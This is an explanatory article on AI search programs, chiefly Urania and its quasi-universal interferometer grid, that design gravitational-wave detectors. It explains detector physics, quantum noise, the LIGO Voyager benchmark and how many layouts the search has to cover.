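# AI-proposed designs for more sensitive gravitational-wave detectors in the 2026 Nature review

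## The Nature review and how gravitational-wave detectors work

On 2 September 2026 the journal *Nature* published "Designing physics experiments with artificial intelligence", a review of computer programs that propose physics experiments. Such a program chooses the components of an experiment and how they connect, and physicists then check whether the proposal makes sense. The review covers gravitational-wave detection among other fields. Gravitational-wave detectors are several kilometres long and use laser light to pick up tiny changes in distance when a ripple in space passes through the Earth. These ripples typically come from two black holes colliding very far away.

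Mario Krenn, professor of machine learning in science at the University of Tübingen, wrote the review with Lukas Heinrich of the Technical University of Munich, Jonathan Klimesch of Tübingen and an international group of colleagues, according to KopalniaWiedzy.pl's Polish news report *Sztuczna inteligencja pomoże projektować eksperymenty naukowe?*. The review's main claim, according to the University of Vienna's press statement *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments*, is that in various areas of physics AI can propose experiments that give more precise results than human-designed ones.

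Physicists have long used computers to tune experiments. Adrien (2026), in *L’IA conçoit désormais des expériences de physique inattendues*, distinguishes this from what newer programs do. A conventional optimiser looks for the best values of a few parameters in an existing design, whereas the newer programs also decide which elements to use, where to put them and how to link them. For example, turning up the laser in an existing detector changes a setting, while adding a mirror that sends escaping light back inside changes the layout, which physicists also call the topology. The programs search the enormous number of possible layouts by simulating candidates before anyone builds them.

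According to Adrien, researchers have applied this approach to quantum optics, particle detectors, neutrino antennas and gravitational-wave detectors. In several of the reviewed works, the resulting layouts match or beat specialists' designs. Laboratories have built some of these layouts, but the gravitational-wave designs exist only in simulation.

The limits that Adrien lists bear directly on that difference. A layout that works on paper is of little use if nobody can build it or if small imperfections ruin it. A program can also produce a layout that performs well without explaining why. KopalniaWiedzy.pl adds that a quick analysis sometimes explains a proposal, while in other cases a long analysis confirms that it works but yields no simple explanation. People also still choose the scientific question, the material constraints and the measure of success. Problems with construction and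 imperfections are a fairly mild limit for a tabletop experiment, since a group can test the proposed layout on an optical table, but nobody can test a four-kilometre detector that way.

### From quantum optics to gravitational waves

Krenn came to the subject as a student in Vienna, while working on a quantum experiment. No one in the group could find an arrangement of components that would show the effects they wanted. According to the University of Vienna, Krenn described the available components mathematically, spent a few hours writing a program that tried combinations of them, and left it running overnight. By morning it had produced a proposed solution, which closer analysis showed to be correct.

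Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived* describes Krenn in a Viennese café in early 2016, studying printouts of results from the program, MELVIN, and unable to make sense of one of them. He first thought the program had a bug. The method has therefore had the problem of unexplained results from the start.

MELVIN combined building blocks. A few years later, Krenn, Jakob Kottmann, Nora Tischler and Alán Aspuru-Guzik replaced these with a more abstract description, published in 2021. Krenn's slides on this work show a quantum-optics experiment as a graph in which each point stands for a path that a photon can take, each line for a pair of photons, and a number on the line for the quantum amplitude of that pair. Krenn credits the new representation with a speed-up of orders of magnitude. Because the numbers are continuous, a program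 can improve an experiment through many small adjustments, whereas earlier it had to swap one part for another and start again. The detector work uses a similar change of description.

Krenn founded a research group at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light in Erlangen in September 2021 and moved it to Tübingen in June 2025, according to the group's page, Artificial Scientist Lab. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari first described the gravitational-wave project in a December 2023 preprint, *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*. Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari work at the California Institute of Technology's LIGO Laboratory, which operates the existing American detectors. *Physical Review X* published the paper in 2025, and the institute in Erlangen announced it that April in *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events in the universe* (2025). The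 AI, Urania, is a search program that adjusts the numbers in a simulated detector, not a chatbot. In simulation, its designs are several times more sensitive than a planned human design in chosen frequency bands.

"More sensitive" has a precise meaning here, and it takes a little physics to state it.

### What a detector has to measure

Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, as a consequence of general relativity, and physicists first observed one directly about a hundred years later. A wave that passes straight down through a detector stretches space along one horizontal direction and shrinks it along the direction at right angles. Half a cycle later the two swap. The size of the effect is the strain, $h$, the fractional change in length. For a detector with two perpendicular arms of length $L$, the difference between the arm lengths changes by

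$$\Delta L = hL.$$

A fairly strong signal has $h = 10^{-21}$. LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, has arms 4 km long, so

$$\Delta L = 10^{-21} \times 4000\ \text{m} = 4 \times 10^{-18}\ \text{m}.$$

That is about one four-hundredth of the width of a proton. The arms are so long because, for a given strain, doubling their length doubles the displacement. LIGO has two detectors, in Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* describes each as a giant L with laser beams bouncing up and down its arms. Virgo in Italy and KAGRA in Japan have a similar layout.

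A detector's output always contains noise, and its effect on a measurement depends on frequency. Physicists therefore plot strain sensitivity, the noise in the readout divided by the detector's response to strain, at each frequency. A more sensitive detector has a lower value. The unit is strain per root hertz because doubling the width of a frequency band doubles the power of the random noise in it, which multiplies the noise amplitude by $\sqrt{2}$. A detector with a flat noise level of $10^{-23}$ per root hertz has a typical noise of $10^{-23} \times \sqrt{100} = 10^{-22}$ across a band 100 Hz wide. A burst with $h = 10^{-21}$ in that band would be ten times larger than this noise.

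A designer can improve the ratio by lowering the noise or by making the detector respond more strongly to the same strain. Urania's designs do both, in different proportions.

### The path of the light through LIGO

The core of LIGO is a Michelson interferometer, a nineteenth-century design. A laser shines on a beamsplitter, a half-transparent mirror that sends half of the light down each arm. A mirror at the end of each arm returns the light to the beamsplitter, where the two beams meet and interfere. The light adds up where crests meet crests and cancels where crests meet troughs. LIGO's control systems hold the arms at lengths that make the beams cancel on the readout side, called the dark port. Nearly all the light then leaves by the other side, back toward the laser.

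A gravitational wave upsets the cancellation. If one arm becomes longer than the other by $\Delta L$, the light in it travels an extra $2\Delta L$ there and back, and the beams return with a phase difference of

$$\Delta\phi = \frac{4\pi\,\Delta L}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength. For LIGO's present infrared lasers, with $\lambda = 1064$ nm, the strain of $10^{-21}$ gives about $5 \times 10^{-11}$ radians, which is less than a hundred-billionth of a full cycle. A little light leaks out of the dark port as a result, and that light carries the signal. The plain Michelson layout produces far too little of it. Nearly everything else in the detector is there to increase the signal, or to keep noise from covering it.

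Each arm has an input mirror near the beamsplitter, facing the end mirror 4 km away. The two mirrors form an arm cavity, in which light goes back and forth many times before it escapes. Every round trip adds to the phase shift. The input mirrors of Advanced LIGO, the present instrument, let about 1.4% of the light through, which increases the phase shift by a factor of roughly $4/0.014$, or almost 300.

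The gain shrinks at higher frequencies because, if the gravitational wave reverses before the light leaves the arm, the later round trips undo the effect of the earlier ones. The response starts to drop at a frequency of about $cT/(8\pi L)$, where $c$ is the speed of light and $T$ is the transmission of the input mirror. With the numbers above, this is about 42 Hz, which is low for an instrument meant to detect signals of several hundred hertz.

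**Power recycling.** Because the readout port is dark, almost all of the light heads back toward the laser. A partly transparent mirror between the laser and the beamsplitter, the power-recycling mirror, returns this light to the interferometer in step with the fresh light, so power builds up. For the planned LIGO Voyager upgrade, Krenn and colleagues put the laser power at 152 W, and *The optical loss study of molecular layer* (2020), which examines how ice on cold mirrors affects detectors, puts the power in the arms at 3 MW. Together, power recycling and the arm cavities would therefore multiply the laser's output by about 20,000.

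**Signal recycling** uses a similar mirror on the dark side, between the beamsplitter and the readout. When a 100 Hz gravitational wave shifts the phase of the laser light back and forth, it creates faint light at two new frequencies, 100 Hz above and 100 Hz below the laser's own. Physicists call the original light the carrier and the faint light the sidebands. The carrier goes back toward the laser, while the sidebands, which contain the signal, go out through the dark port. A mirror there therefore acts on the signal and leaves the carrier mostly unaffected.

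The signal-recycling mirror sends part of the signal back into the arms. The effect depends on how transparent the mirror is and on its position, to within a fraction of a wavelength. In one position, which Advanced LIGO uses, the mirror helps the signal leave the arm cavities sooner, and the detector responds well up to several hundred hertz. In another position, the mirror makes the signal build up around one chosen frequency but weakens the response at others. This trade-off is one reason a detector designed for a narrow band can be more sensitive within that band than an all-purpose detector, and any fair comparison between designs has to account for it.

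**Homodyne readout.** A photodetector registers only the power of light and is blind to phase. To read a phase, the detector has to overlap the signal with a reference beam from the same laser, the local oscillator. If the reference has amplitude $A$ and the signal a much smaller amplitude $s$, the power of the sum is approximately

$$A^2 + 2As\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the phase between them. The second term is the useful one. The strong reference multiplies the weak signal, and the choice of $\theta$ decides which part of the signal shows up. In a balanced homodyne readout the two beams meet at a further beamsplitter with a photodetector on each side, and subtracting one detector's current from the other's removes the $A^2$.

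Light has two such parts, called quadratures. Fluctuations in the amplitude quadrature make the light brighter or dimmer, and fluctuations in the phase quadrature move its crests forward or back. In a plain detector, the gravitational-wave signal is in the phase quadrature. An operator who turns $\theta$ away from it will read a mixture of the two, which may be useful because of where the noise comes from.

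**Squeezed vacuum.** Even a beam path with no light in it has a fluctuating electromagnetic field. This vacuum field enters the interferometer through the dark port, travels to the arm mirrors and returns with the signal. It is the main source of quantum noise. Quantum mechanics puts a lower limit on the product of the fluctuations in the field's two quadratures, but either can be smaller if the other is larger. A squeezer, essentially a special crystal pumped by a laser, produces a vacuum field with smaller fluctuations in one quadrature and larger ones in the other. LIGO sends this field in through the dark port in place of ordinary vacuum. A Faraday isolator, a one-way device for light, lets the squeezed field in and steers the outgoing signal to the readout.

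Physicists measure squeezing in decibels. Ten decibels, the most that Krenn and colleagues allow in their designs, reduces the noise power to a tenth of its unsqueezed level and the noise amplitude to 0.32. *Observation of squeezed light in the 2 μm region* (2018) describes earlier demonstrations of squeezing at the German-British detector GEO600 and at LIGO Hanford. Even a small loss of light weakens the squeezing considerably, because ordinary vacuum fluctuations replace the lost light. A 10% loss reduces 10 decibels of squeezing to about 7.

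### Quantum noise and the standard quantum limit

The vacuum field does damage in two ways.

The first, shot noise, occurs because light arrives as photons at random moments. A count that averages $N$ photons fluctuates by about $\sqrt{N}$. The 3 MW in one of Voyager's arms amount to some $3 \times 10^{25}$ photons per second at a wavelength of 2 µm, so the fluctuation over one second is about $5 \times 10^{12}$ photons, or two parts in ten trillion. The signal grows faster with power than this fluctuation does, so detectors use power recycling to increase the light and reduce the relative shot noise.

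But light also pushes on the mirrors. Three megawatts of light reflecting off a mirror exert a force of $2P/c$, or 0.02 newtons, which is the weight of a two-gram object. The suspension can balance the steady part of this force, but the number of photons fluctuates, so the force does too, and the mirror moves slightly at random. This radiation-pressure noise increases with more light. It is worst at low frequencies, because a slowly varying force has more time to move the mirror. For a given force, the displacement of a free mass is inversely proportional to the square of the frequency.

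So a designer who turns up the laser lowers one noise and raises the other. At each frequency there is a best power, and the noise at that power is the standard quantum limit. The formula for it takes only a few steps. Write $S_x$ for the noise power with which shot noise blurs the measured difference in arm length, and $S_F$ for the noise power of the random force. Quantum mechanics ties them together, so that a finer measurement means a stronger random push:

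$$S_x S_F \geq \hbar^2,$$

where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant. A force that varies at angular frequency $\Omega$ (which is $2\pi$ times the ordinary frequency) moves a free mass $\mu$ by an amount proportional to $1/(\mu\Omega^2)$. If the two noises are independent, their powers add:

$$S_{\text{total}} = S_x + \frac{S_F}{\mu^2\Omega^4} \geq \frac{2\hbar}{\mu\Omega^2}.$$

The lower bound holds with equality when both terms are the same size. Now, four mirrors take part, two in each arm, and the light pushes each of them in the direction that changes the arm-length difference. The difference therefore reacts four times as readily as a single mirror of mass $m$ would, which makes $\mu = m/4$. Putting that in, dividing by $L^2$ to turn displacement into strain, and taking the square root gives

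$$h_{\text{SQL}} = \sqrt{\frac{8\hbar}{m\,\Omega^2 L^2}}.$$

This example uses mirrors of 200 kg, the largest mass that Krenn and colleagues allow, with arms of 4 km and a frequency of 100 Hz, which gives an angular frequency of $\Omega = 628$ per second. The numerator is $8 \times 1.05 \times 10^{-34} = 8.4 \times 10^{-34}$. The denominator is $200 \times 628^2 \times 4000^2 = 1.26 \times 10^{15}$. The ratio is $6.7 \times 10^{-49}$, and its square root is about $8.2 \times 10^{-25}$ per root hertz.

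The limit is inversely proportional to frequency and to the square root of the mirror mass. It is ten times higher at 10 Hz than at 100 Hz, and ten times lower at 1000 Hz. Advanced LIGO, with its 40 kg mirrors, has a limit of $1.8 \times 10^{-24}$ per root hertz at 100 Hz, more than twice as high. The limit does not depend on laser power, which only determines the frequency at which a detector comes closest to it. A plain detector reaches the limit at a single frequency, with too much shot noise above that frequency and too much radiation-pressure noise below it.

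The name suggests something final, but the derivation contains an assumption that a designer is free to break, namely that the two noises are independent. They needn't be, because both come from the same vacuum field. Its phase fluctuations, $a_p$, show up as shot noise. Its amplitude fluctuations, $a_a$, beat against the carrier in the arms, push the mirrors, and so end up in the phase of the outgoing light as well. Leaving aside constant factors, the phase quadrature at the readout is

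$$b_p = a_p - K a_a + \text{signal},$$

where $K$ measures how strongly the light moves the mirrors. It grows with the power, shrinks with the mirror mass, and falls steeply as the frequency rises. With ordinary vacuum, the total noise power is then $\tfrac{1}{2}h_{\text{SQL}}^2\,(K + 1/K)$, which is smallest at $K = 1$ and equals the standard quantum limit there.

If the operator squeezes the phase quadrature, the noise from $a_p$ goes down, but the noise from $a_a$ goes up by the same factor, exactly as if the laser power had been increased. That helps at high frequencies and hurts at low ones, and it does not get below the limit at any frequency. The operator should instead squeeze the combination $a_p - K a_a$, which is what reaches the readout. This is also a single quadrature, but tilted, and quantum mechanics permits squeezing it as much as any other. With 10 decibels of squeezing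 at the right tilt and no losses, the noise at 100 Hz in the example above drops from $8.2 \times 10^{-25}$ to about $2.6 \times 10^{-25}$ per root hertz.

Because $K$ changes with frequency, the right squeezing angle does too. LIGO handles this with a filter cavity, a pair of mirrors that the squeezed field reaches before entering the interferometer. Sidebands close to the carrier frequency enter the cavity and pick up an extra phase, while those further away reflect straight off it, so the squeezing angle differs between low and high frequencies.

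Another possibility is to cancel the radiation-pressure noise at the readout. The amplitude fluctuations that pushed the mirrors leave through the dark port along with the signal. A readout at the right homodyne angle mixes some of the amplitude quadrature into the measurement, which can cancel the $K a_a$ term and leave only shot noise. Here too the right angle depends on frequency, so cancelling the noise over a wide band requires a filter cavity in front of the readout. Both methods use parts that physicists already understand, and a program that searches over arrangements of mirrors, squeezers and adjustable lengths can in principle find either. In a real detector the size of the benefit depends on how much light is lost, because losses weaken the correlations that both methods rely on.

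### Heat and shaking ground

Quantum noise is not the only thing that moves mirrors, or seems to.

Thermal noise comes from the random motion of atoms. The worst of it arises in the mirror coatings, stacks of thin layers that make the surface reflective. Krenn and colleagues note that this coating Brownian noise is the dominant thermal noise in detectors with cold silicon mirrors. The surface of the coating ripples slightly, and a ripple affects the light in the same way as a real change in distance. Wider laser spots reduce the noise by averaging over more of the surface. The noise amplitude is proportional to the square root of the temperature, so cooling from room temperature to 123 K removes only about a third of it if nothing else changes. Using a material in which vibrations lose little energy matters at least as much, because it concentrates the thermal motion at a few sharp resonances,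 away from the frequencies that the detector uses.

Seismic noise, caused by ground motion, dominates at the lowest frequencies. To reduce it, the mirrors hang from chains of pendulums. Above its natural frequency, a pendulum transmits less of the shaking at its top as the frequency rises. At 10 Hz, an ideal pendulum that swings once a second cuts the motion by a factor of 100, and a chain of four cuts it by $10^8$. The moving ground also pulls on the mirrors directly through gravity, which no suspension or shield can block. The best available remedy for this Newtonian noise is to measure the ground motion with many seismometers, calculate the pull and subtract it from the data.

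Detectors also have laser noise, because a real laser's frequency and power fluctuate slightly. A perfectly symmetric Michelson interferometer cancels this noise at the dark port. Unusual layouts may lack that symmetry, so anyone comparing designs has to calculate the noise for each one. Krenn and colleagues did this and included both laser and quantum noise in their main comparisons, but they treated thermal noise mostly in a separate analysis. Treating thermal noise separately suits higher frequencies, where quantum noise dominates, better than lower ones.

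### LIGO Voyager, the human design

The benchmark for Urania's designs is LIGO Voyager, a plan for a thorough upgrade of the existing observatory. Voyager would keep the sites, the 4 km arms and the basic layout. *A Cryogenic Silicon Interferometer for Gravitational-wave Detection* (2020) describes the design, which would reuse nearly all the present infrastructure, including the elaborate vibration isolation. The main changes are to the material and temperature of the mirrors and the colour of the light.

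Voyager replaces Advanced LIGO's room-temperature fused silica mirrors with large blocks of crystalline silicon at 123 K. *Observation of squeezed light in the 2 μm region* explains that silicon at this temperature has low mechanical losses and does not expand or contract with small changes in temperature. The laser wavelength moves to about 2 µm, where amorphous silicon, a promising coating, absorbs less light. Heavier mirrors and 3 MW of laser power in the arms reduce quantum noise, and squeezing reduces it further.

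The plan for Voyager has changed since physicists proposed it in 2012. *Study of Parametric Instability of gravitational wave detectors using silicon test masses* (2016) mentions three early variants, Red, Green and Blue. The Blue variant had 204 kg mirrors, a 300 to 700 W laser, 2 to 5 MW of power in the arms, 10 decibels of squeezing with a 300 m filter cavity, and a thirtyfold subtraction of Newtonian noise. By 2018 the design used 100 kg mirrors, which by the formula above would raise the standard quantum limit by a factor of 1.4. Krenn and colleagues then capped mirror mass at 200 kg, so the later comparisons assume the heavier kind of mirror.

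If Voyager works as planned, it should detect merging neutron stars at 4 to 5 times the present distance, according to *The optical loss study of molecular layer*. The volume within reach grows as the cube of the distance, so Voyager would detect roughly 64 to 125 times as many events if the sources are spread evenly. *A Cryogenic Silicon Interferometer for Gravitational-wave Detection* mentions thousands of neutron-star pairs.

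Voyager, the benchmark for these designs, hasn't been built either. The same study of molecular layers found a problem that could stop it from working at its intended temperature of 123 K. Residual gas in the vacuum system, mostly water, freezes onto cold mirrors. Water absorbs light more strongly at 2 µm than at 1.5 µm, and with 3 MW in the arms, even a thin film could absorb enough heat to prevent the mirrors from staying that cold. High power also causes other problems, such as the parametric instability in the title of the 2016 paper, in which the light feeds energy into a vibration of the mirror until the vibration grows out of control. Comparing Voyager with one of Urania's designs therefore means comparing two calculations, although engineers have spent over a decade looking for weak points in Voyager and have not done the same for Urania's design.

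As the baseline for each frequency band, Krenn and colleagues used the Voyager layout with its more than 50 settings re-optimised for that band. Voyager is an all-purpose detector, so a design that concentrates on, say, 800 to 3000 Hz would outperform the original there partly because its settings suit that band better. If a design from Urania still outperforms the re-optimised Voyager, the advantage should come from its layout, provided the optimiser found settings for Voyager that are close to the best possible ones.

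## Turning the choice of layout into a continuous search

Even a handful of parts can be arranged in far too many layouts to list them all, tune each one and keep the best, which would be the simplest way to find a better layout than Voyager's.

### Counting the layouts

Krenn and colleagues estimate the number of possible layouts for one laser and a fixed number of parts, each a beamsplitter or a mirror. With $n$ beamsplitters and $m$ mirrors, they multiply the numbers of options for three choices.

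Each beamsplitter can face one of two ways, reflecting the laser light either up or down. This gives a factor of $2^n$.

The beamsplitters also need places, and the first can only go in the laser beam. Light can leave it straight ahead, upward or downward. The laser lights only two of these paths directly, but a mirror further along can send light into the third, so the second beamsplitter has three possible places. It takes up one path and opens three new ones, which leaves five places for the third beamsplitter, seven for the fourth, and so on. Multiplying these options for $n$ beamsplitters gives $1 \times 3 \times 5 \times \dots \times (2n-1)$, written $(2n-1)!!$.

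That leaves the mirrors. The $n$ beamsplitters divide the light's path into $3n+1$ segments, and each segment can hold any number of mirrors. There are $\binom{3n+m}{m}$ ways to distribute $m$ identical mirrors among them. The total for $N$ parts is the sum over all ways of dividing them into beamsplitters and mirrors:

$$\sum_{n=0}^{N} 2^n\,(2n-1)!!\,\binom{3n+m}{m}, \qquad m = N-n.$$

The signal also has to reach a readout, which this count takes to be two detectors. After $n$ beamsplitters, light can leave on $2n+1$ paths, so each layout allows $\binom{2n+1}{2}$ pairs of detector positions.

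| Beamsplitters | Mirrors | Layouts | Detector pairs per layout | Layouts with detectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 × 1 × 10 = 20 | 3 | 60 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 × 3 × 7 = 84 | 10 | 840 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 × 15 × 1 = 120 | 21 | 2,520 |
| Total | | 225 | | 3,420 |

(The 2023 preprint prints slightly different binomials, which do not reproduce its own totals. The forms above do.)

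Five parts give 59,759 layouts, or 2,598,330 with detectors. Eight parts give 1,053,846,769 before anyone has placed a detector, and about 122 billion afterwards.

The formula's totals are only a rough guide to the size of the problem. LIGO's core has one beamsplitter, two recycling mirrors and two mirrors in each arm. The formula gives 168 arrangements of one beamsplitter and six mirrors, and it counts LIGO's core twice because turning the beamsplitter the other way produces its mirror image. Krenn and colleagues accept that many of the layouts will perform equally well or be useless for detecting gravitational waves. The formula also misses some useful layouts, because it assumes that paths only branch and never rejoin. That excludes ring cavities, in which light travels around a loop, and Mach–Zehnder interferometers, which split a beam and recombine it at a second beamsplitter.

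Each layout also has its own settings to tune. Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) report in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* that one simulation of a small detector with a single beamsplitter takes about 0.2 seconds. If tuning a layout took 10,000 simulations, one processor would need about 67,000 years to tune the billion layouts with eight parts. Voyager has more than eight parts, including its squeezer, filter cavity and readout.

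A cleverer search could skip most of the bad layouts, but it would need guidance on where the good ones are. Swapping one part for another provides little, because the new detector's performance may be almost unrelated to the old one's. Krenn and colleagues therefore looked for a way to make the choice of layout continuous, as Krenn had done earlier in quantum optics.

### A grid that can become many detectors

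The universal interferometer, or UIFO, is a single large interferometer with so many adjustable parts that different settings turn it into different detectors. The idea comes from neural networks, in which the same wiring can compute very different functions depending on the numbers stored in it.

The universal interferometer is a square grid of cells, with beams running along its rows and columns. Each cell has either a beamsplitter or a Faraday isolator at its centre and a mirror on each of its four sides, so light must pass through a mirror to enter or leave. Light enters the grid through openings along the left, top and bottom edges, each with either a laser or a source of squeezed vacuum. A balanced homodyne readout on the right edge detects the signal. A gravitational wave affects the horizontal and vertical beams in opposite ways, as it does in LIGO's two arms.

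The table lists the settings of each part. Most of the ranges come from Krenn and colleagues, who based them on Voyager to keep the designs feasible. The laser limit comes from *ADAPT for Science* by Feng, Ni and colleagues (2026), who tune detectors in the same kind of grid.

| Part | Settings | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laser | Power, phase | Up to 200 W, any phase |
| Squeezer | Amount of squeezing, squeezing angle | Up to 10 decibels, any angle |
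| Mirror | Transmission, fine position, mass | Transmission of at least 15 parts per million, mass from 10 g to 200 kg |
| Beamsplitter | Transmission, fine position | Transmission of at least 15 parts per million |
| Space between parts | Length | 10 cm to 4 km |

"Fine position" means a shift of a fraction of a wavelength, which changes the phase of the light. Only a few of the optics have this setting, so the search often compensates by building a short, leaky cavity just to shift the phase. The range of masses is also unusually wide: the lightest permitted mirror has one twenty-thousandth of the mass of the heaviest, so light can move it far more easily.

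A 3×3 grid has up to 187 settings, a 4×4 grid up to 310 and a 5×5 grid up to 463, so the number of settings grows a little more slowly than the number of cells. Krenn and colleagues use just over 50 settings to describe Voyager directly.

The lengths cannot all vary independently. If two beamsplitters in the top row are 3 km apart, the two below them must be too, or the vertical beams would miss them. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues, who use a reduced version of the grid, therefore express each gap between rows or columns as a fraction of a total length of at most 4 km. They place the mirrors at fractions of those gaps, with a minimum spacing so that no two mirrors overlap.

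### What a Faraday isolator adds

An ordinary beamsplitter that sends 30% of the light from one side to another also sends 30% of the light returning along the same route. This is a problem at the dark port, where squeezed vacuum has to go in and the signal has to come out. If a half-transparent mirror were placed there, half of the squeezed field would miss the interferometer, which alone would reduce 10 decibels of squeezing to 2.6. Half of the signal would also miss the readout.

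A Faraday isolator avoids this by using polarisation, the direction in which the light's electric field oscillates. Inside it, a material in a magnetic field rotates the polarisation by 45 degrees in the same direction whichever way the light is travelling, so the polarisation of light that passes through and comes back has turned by 90 degrees. A polarising beamsplitter, which transmits one polarisation and reflects the one at right angles to it, then sends the returning light out by a different route.

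The isolators in the grid have four ports, and Krenn and colleagues suggest building them from a polarising beamsplitter with a rotator at each port. Their diagrams mark each isolator's direction with an arrow. If the arrow points right, light entering from the right travels against it and goes straight through to the left, but light entering from the left turns and leaves at the top or bottom. No setting of an ordinary beamsplitter can do that, so the search still faces an either-or choice between an isolator and a beamsplitter.

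### How a setting removes a part

A mirror with a transmission of 1 lets all the light through, as if it were not there. At the lowest permitted transmission, it blocks almost all the light and cuts off whatever is behind it. A beamsplitter that transmits everything lets two beams cross without mixing, and one that reflects everything only turns them through a right angle. Values in between give ordinary, partly transparent optics, so the intermediate steps of the search are also interferometers that the simulator can evaluate.

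An arm cavity shows how smooth the change is. Take a perfect end mirror, an input mirror of transmission $T$, and a length that keeps the returning light in step with the fresh light. The power inside the cavity, relative to the power arriving at it, is then

$$\frac{1+\sqrt{1-T}}{1-\sqrt{1-T}}.$$

For $T = 0.014$, as in Advanced LIGO, this is about 284. For $T = 0.5$ it is 5.8, and for $T = 1$ it is 1, because there is no longer a cavity. A program that starts at $T = 0.5$ can try slightly higher and lower values and move toward whichever gives the better detector. This makes $T$ small if the cavity helps and raises it to 1 if the cavity does harm. Since $T = 1$ is equivalent to having no input mirror, adjusting this number also changes the layout.

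Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues note that a laser or a squeezer has no effect once its setting is zero, but even a fully transparent mirror still loses at least 5 parts per million of the light and can be damaged by too much power. Someone has to take the mirror out of the model to eliminate these effects. They also mention a general drawback of the method, that the program has to tune a larger system with many parts it probably does not need.

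Some choices remain outside the continuous settings, including the size of the grid, the position of the readout, the type of light source at each opening, whether a cell contains a beamsplitter or an isolator, and which way that part faces. Feng and colleagues write the choices for a 3×3 grid as a string of 21 symbols, nine for the cells and twelve for the openings around the edge. Each cell symbol has eight possible values, for a beamsplitter or a one-way beamsplitter in any of four orientations, so the cells alone allow $8^9$, or about 134 million, different starting grids.

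This is a much easier version of the original problem, because each of these grids contains a huge number of layouts, many of them shared with other grids, so a search can find a good detector without getting every symbol right. *Generative Optical Design*, a Caltech Experimental Gravity project page from Adhikari's group, puts the number of configurations of a 5×5 grid at roughly $10^{30}$. The page gives no derivation, but 25 cells have 100 mirrors in total, and if each mirror is either present or absent, there are $2^{100}$ combinations, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$.

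### Writing Voyager into the grid

Krenn and colleagues show one way to reproduce all of Voyager in the universal interferometer, with most of the unused optics set to full transmission. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues do the same for a simplified LIGO in their 3×3 grid.

LIGO's core fits almost entirely into a single cell. In one possible arrangement, the laser shines down from the top edge of a 3×3 grid onto the central cell, where the beamsplitter has a transmission of one half. The mirror above the beamsplitter acts as the power-recycling mirror, and the mirror on its right, facing the readout, acts as the signal-recycling mirror. The mirrors on the left and below are the input mirrors of the two arms. The next mirror in each of those directions belongs to the neighbouring cell and acts as an end mirror when set to the lowest permitted transmission. The space in front of it can be almost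 4 km long. The cells between the laser and the core, and between the core and the readout, let the light straight through.

Adding squeezing requires replacing the beamsplitter in the cell to the right of the core with a Faraday isolator. When oriented correctly, the isolator sends squeezed vacuum from the top edge into the interferometer and lets the returning signal continue to the readout. The filter cavity needs more mirrors and another isolator.

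In this arrangement, the space between each arm's two mirrors is empty, as the design rules require. Those rules allow at most 2 kW through any optic, and Voyager's arms hold 3 MW, so even a transparent leftover mirror in the middle of an arm would exceed the limit by a factor of 1,500. The grid can therefore represent a high-power cavity only where two mirrors face each other directly.

### Why it is only quasi-universal

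The grid resembles the universal circuits that physicists use to process light on chips. An ideal circuit has $N$ input and $N$ output channels, and the light in each output is a combination of the inputs. A unitary matrix, which conserves total power, describes these combinations. *Universal linear manipulation via routing and projective measurements* (2026) defines a scheme as universal if it can produce every such matrix, apart from phase shifts on the individual channels.

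Michael Reck and colleagues found a triangular mesh of beamsplitters with this property in 1994. Clements, Humphreys and colleagues (2016), in *An Optimal Design for Universal Multiport Interferometers*, found a rectangular one. Both need $N(N-1)/2$ beamsplitters, which is 36 for nine channels. The longest path crosses $2N-3$ beamsplitters in the triangle (15 for nine channels) but only $N$ in the rectangle (9), so the rectangle loses less light. To prove that their mesh is universal, Clements and colleagues start from the desired matrix and choose the settings of one beamsplitter so that one entry becomes zero. They repeat this in an order that never disturbs the earlier zeros, until only phase shifts are left. Reversing the steps gives the settings of the whole circuit without a search.

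Caltech Experimental Gravity claims that this guarantee also holds for the universal interferometer, and that the interferometer can represent every known detector layout. The claim about known layouts is plausible, because one can check it layout by layout, as with Voyager. But the guarantee does not follow, because the proof covers only light that passes through the mesh once, at a single frequency. In a detector, mirrors send the light back and forth, so the matrix varies with frequency, and a useful design needs a good response over a whole band. A grid of fixed size also has a limited number of cavities, which restricts how complicated that response can be. Krenn and colleagues themselves use the more cautious name "quasi-universal interferometer".

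Krenn and colleagues also list the physical restrictions on all their designs. Some of these only narrow the search. The light entering the grid is Gaussian, which covers laser light and squeezed vacuum but not more exotic quantum states, such as those designed for correcting errors in quantum computers. The readout is always homodyne and never counts single photons. The settings stay constant during a measurement, and the squeezers sit only at the edge of the grid, so no design can have a squeezing crystal inside one of its cavities. Better detectors may exist outside these limits, and the team suggests looking for them.

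Other simplifications can make a design look better than it would be if built. The model is single-mode, meaning that every beam keeps one ideal shape. Real mirrors are slightly uneven and cavities never match each other perfectly, so some light ends up in other shapes and is lost from the signal. Finesse, the simulator that Krenn and colleagues use, can represent a beam as a sum of many shapes, according to the description of the program in *A matter of perspective* (2025). A later search could include this effect, but the simulations would be slower. The same paper describes Finesse as mainly suited to linear systems that change slowly, if at all, so a search without those two restrictions would probably need a different simulator.

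The mirrors in the model are also free masses, with no suspension. This is a good approximation for a mirror that swings about once a second, because the frequency bands that Krenn and colleagues chose all start at 10 Hz or above. But a real suspension also has resonances at higher frequencies, which the model leaves out.

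## How a candidate is scored and how Urania searches

Once every setting of the universal interferometer has a value, the grid describes one complete detector. Urania compares detectors by a single number, the loss, which is lower for a better detector. Finesse, the program that simulates the light in the grid, performs most of the loss calculation.

### How Finesse computes the sensitivity

Finesse's developers began writing it in 1997 for GEO600. *Interferometer Techniques for Gravitational-Wave Detection* (2009), which two of them co-wrote, describes how they continued developing it for LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA. Krenn and colleagues run Finesse through PyKat, a Python package that automates the simulations.

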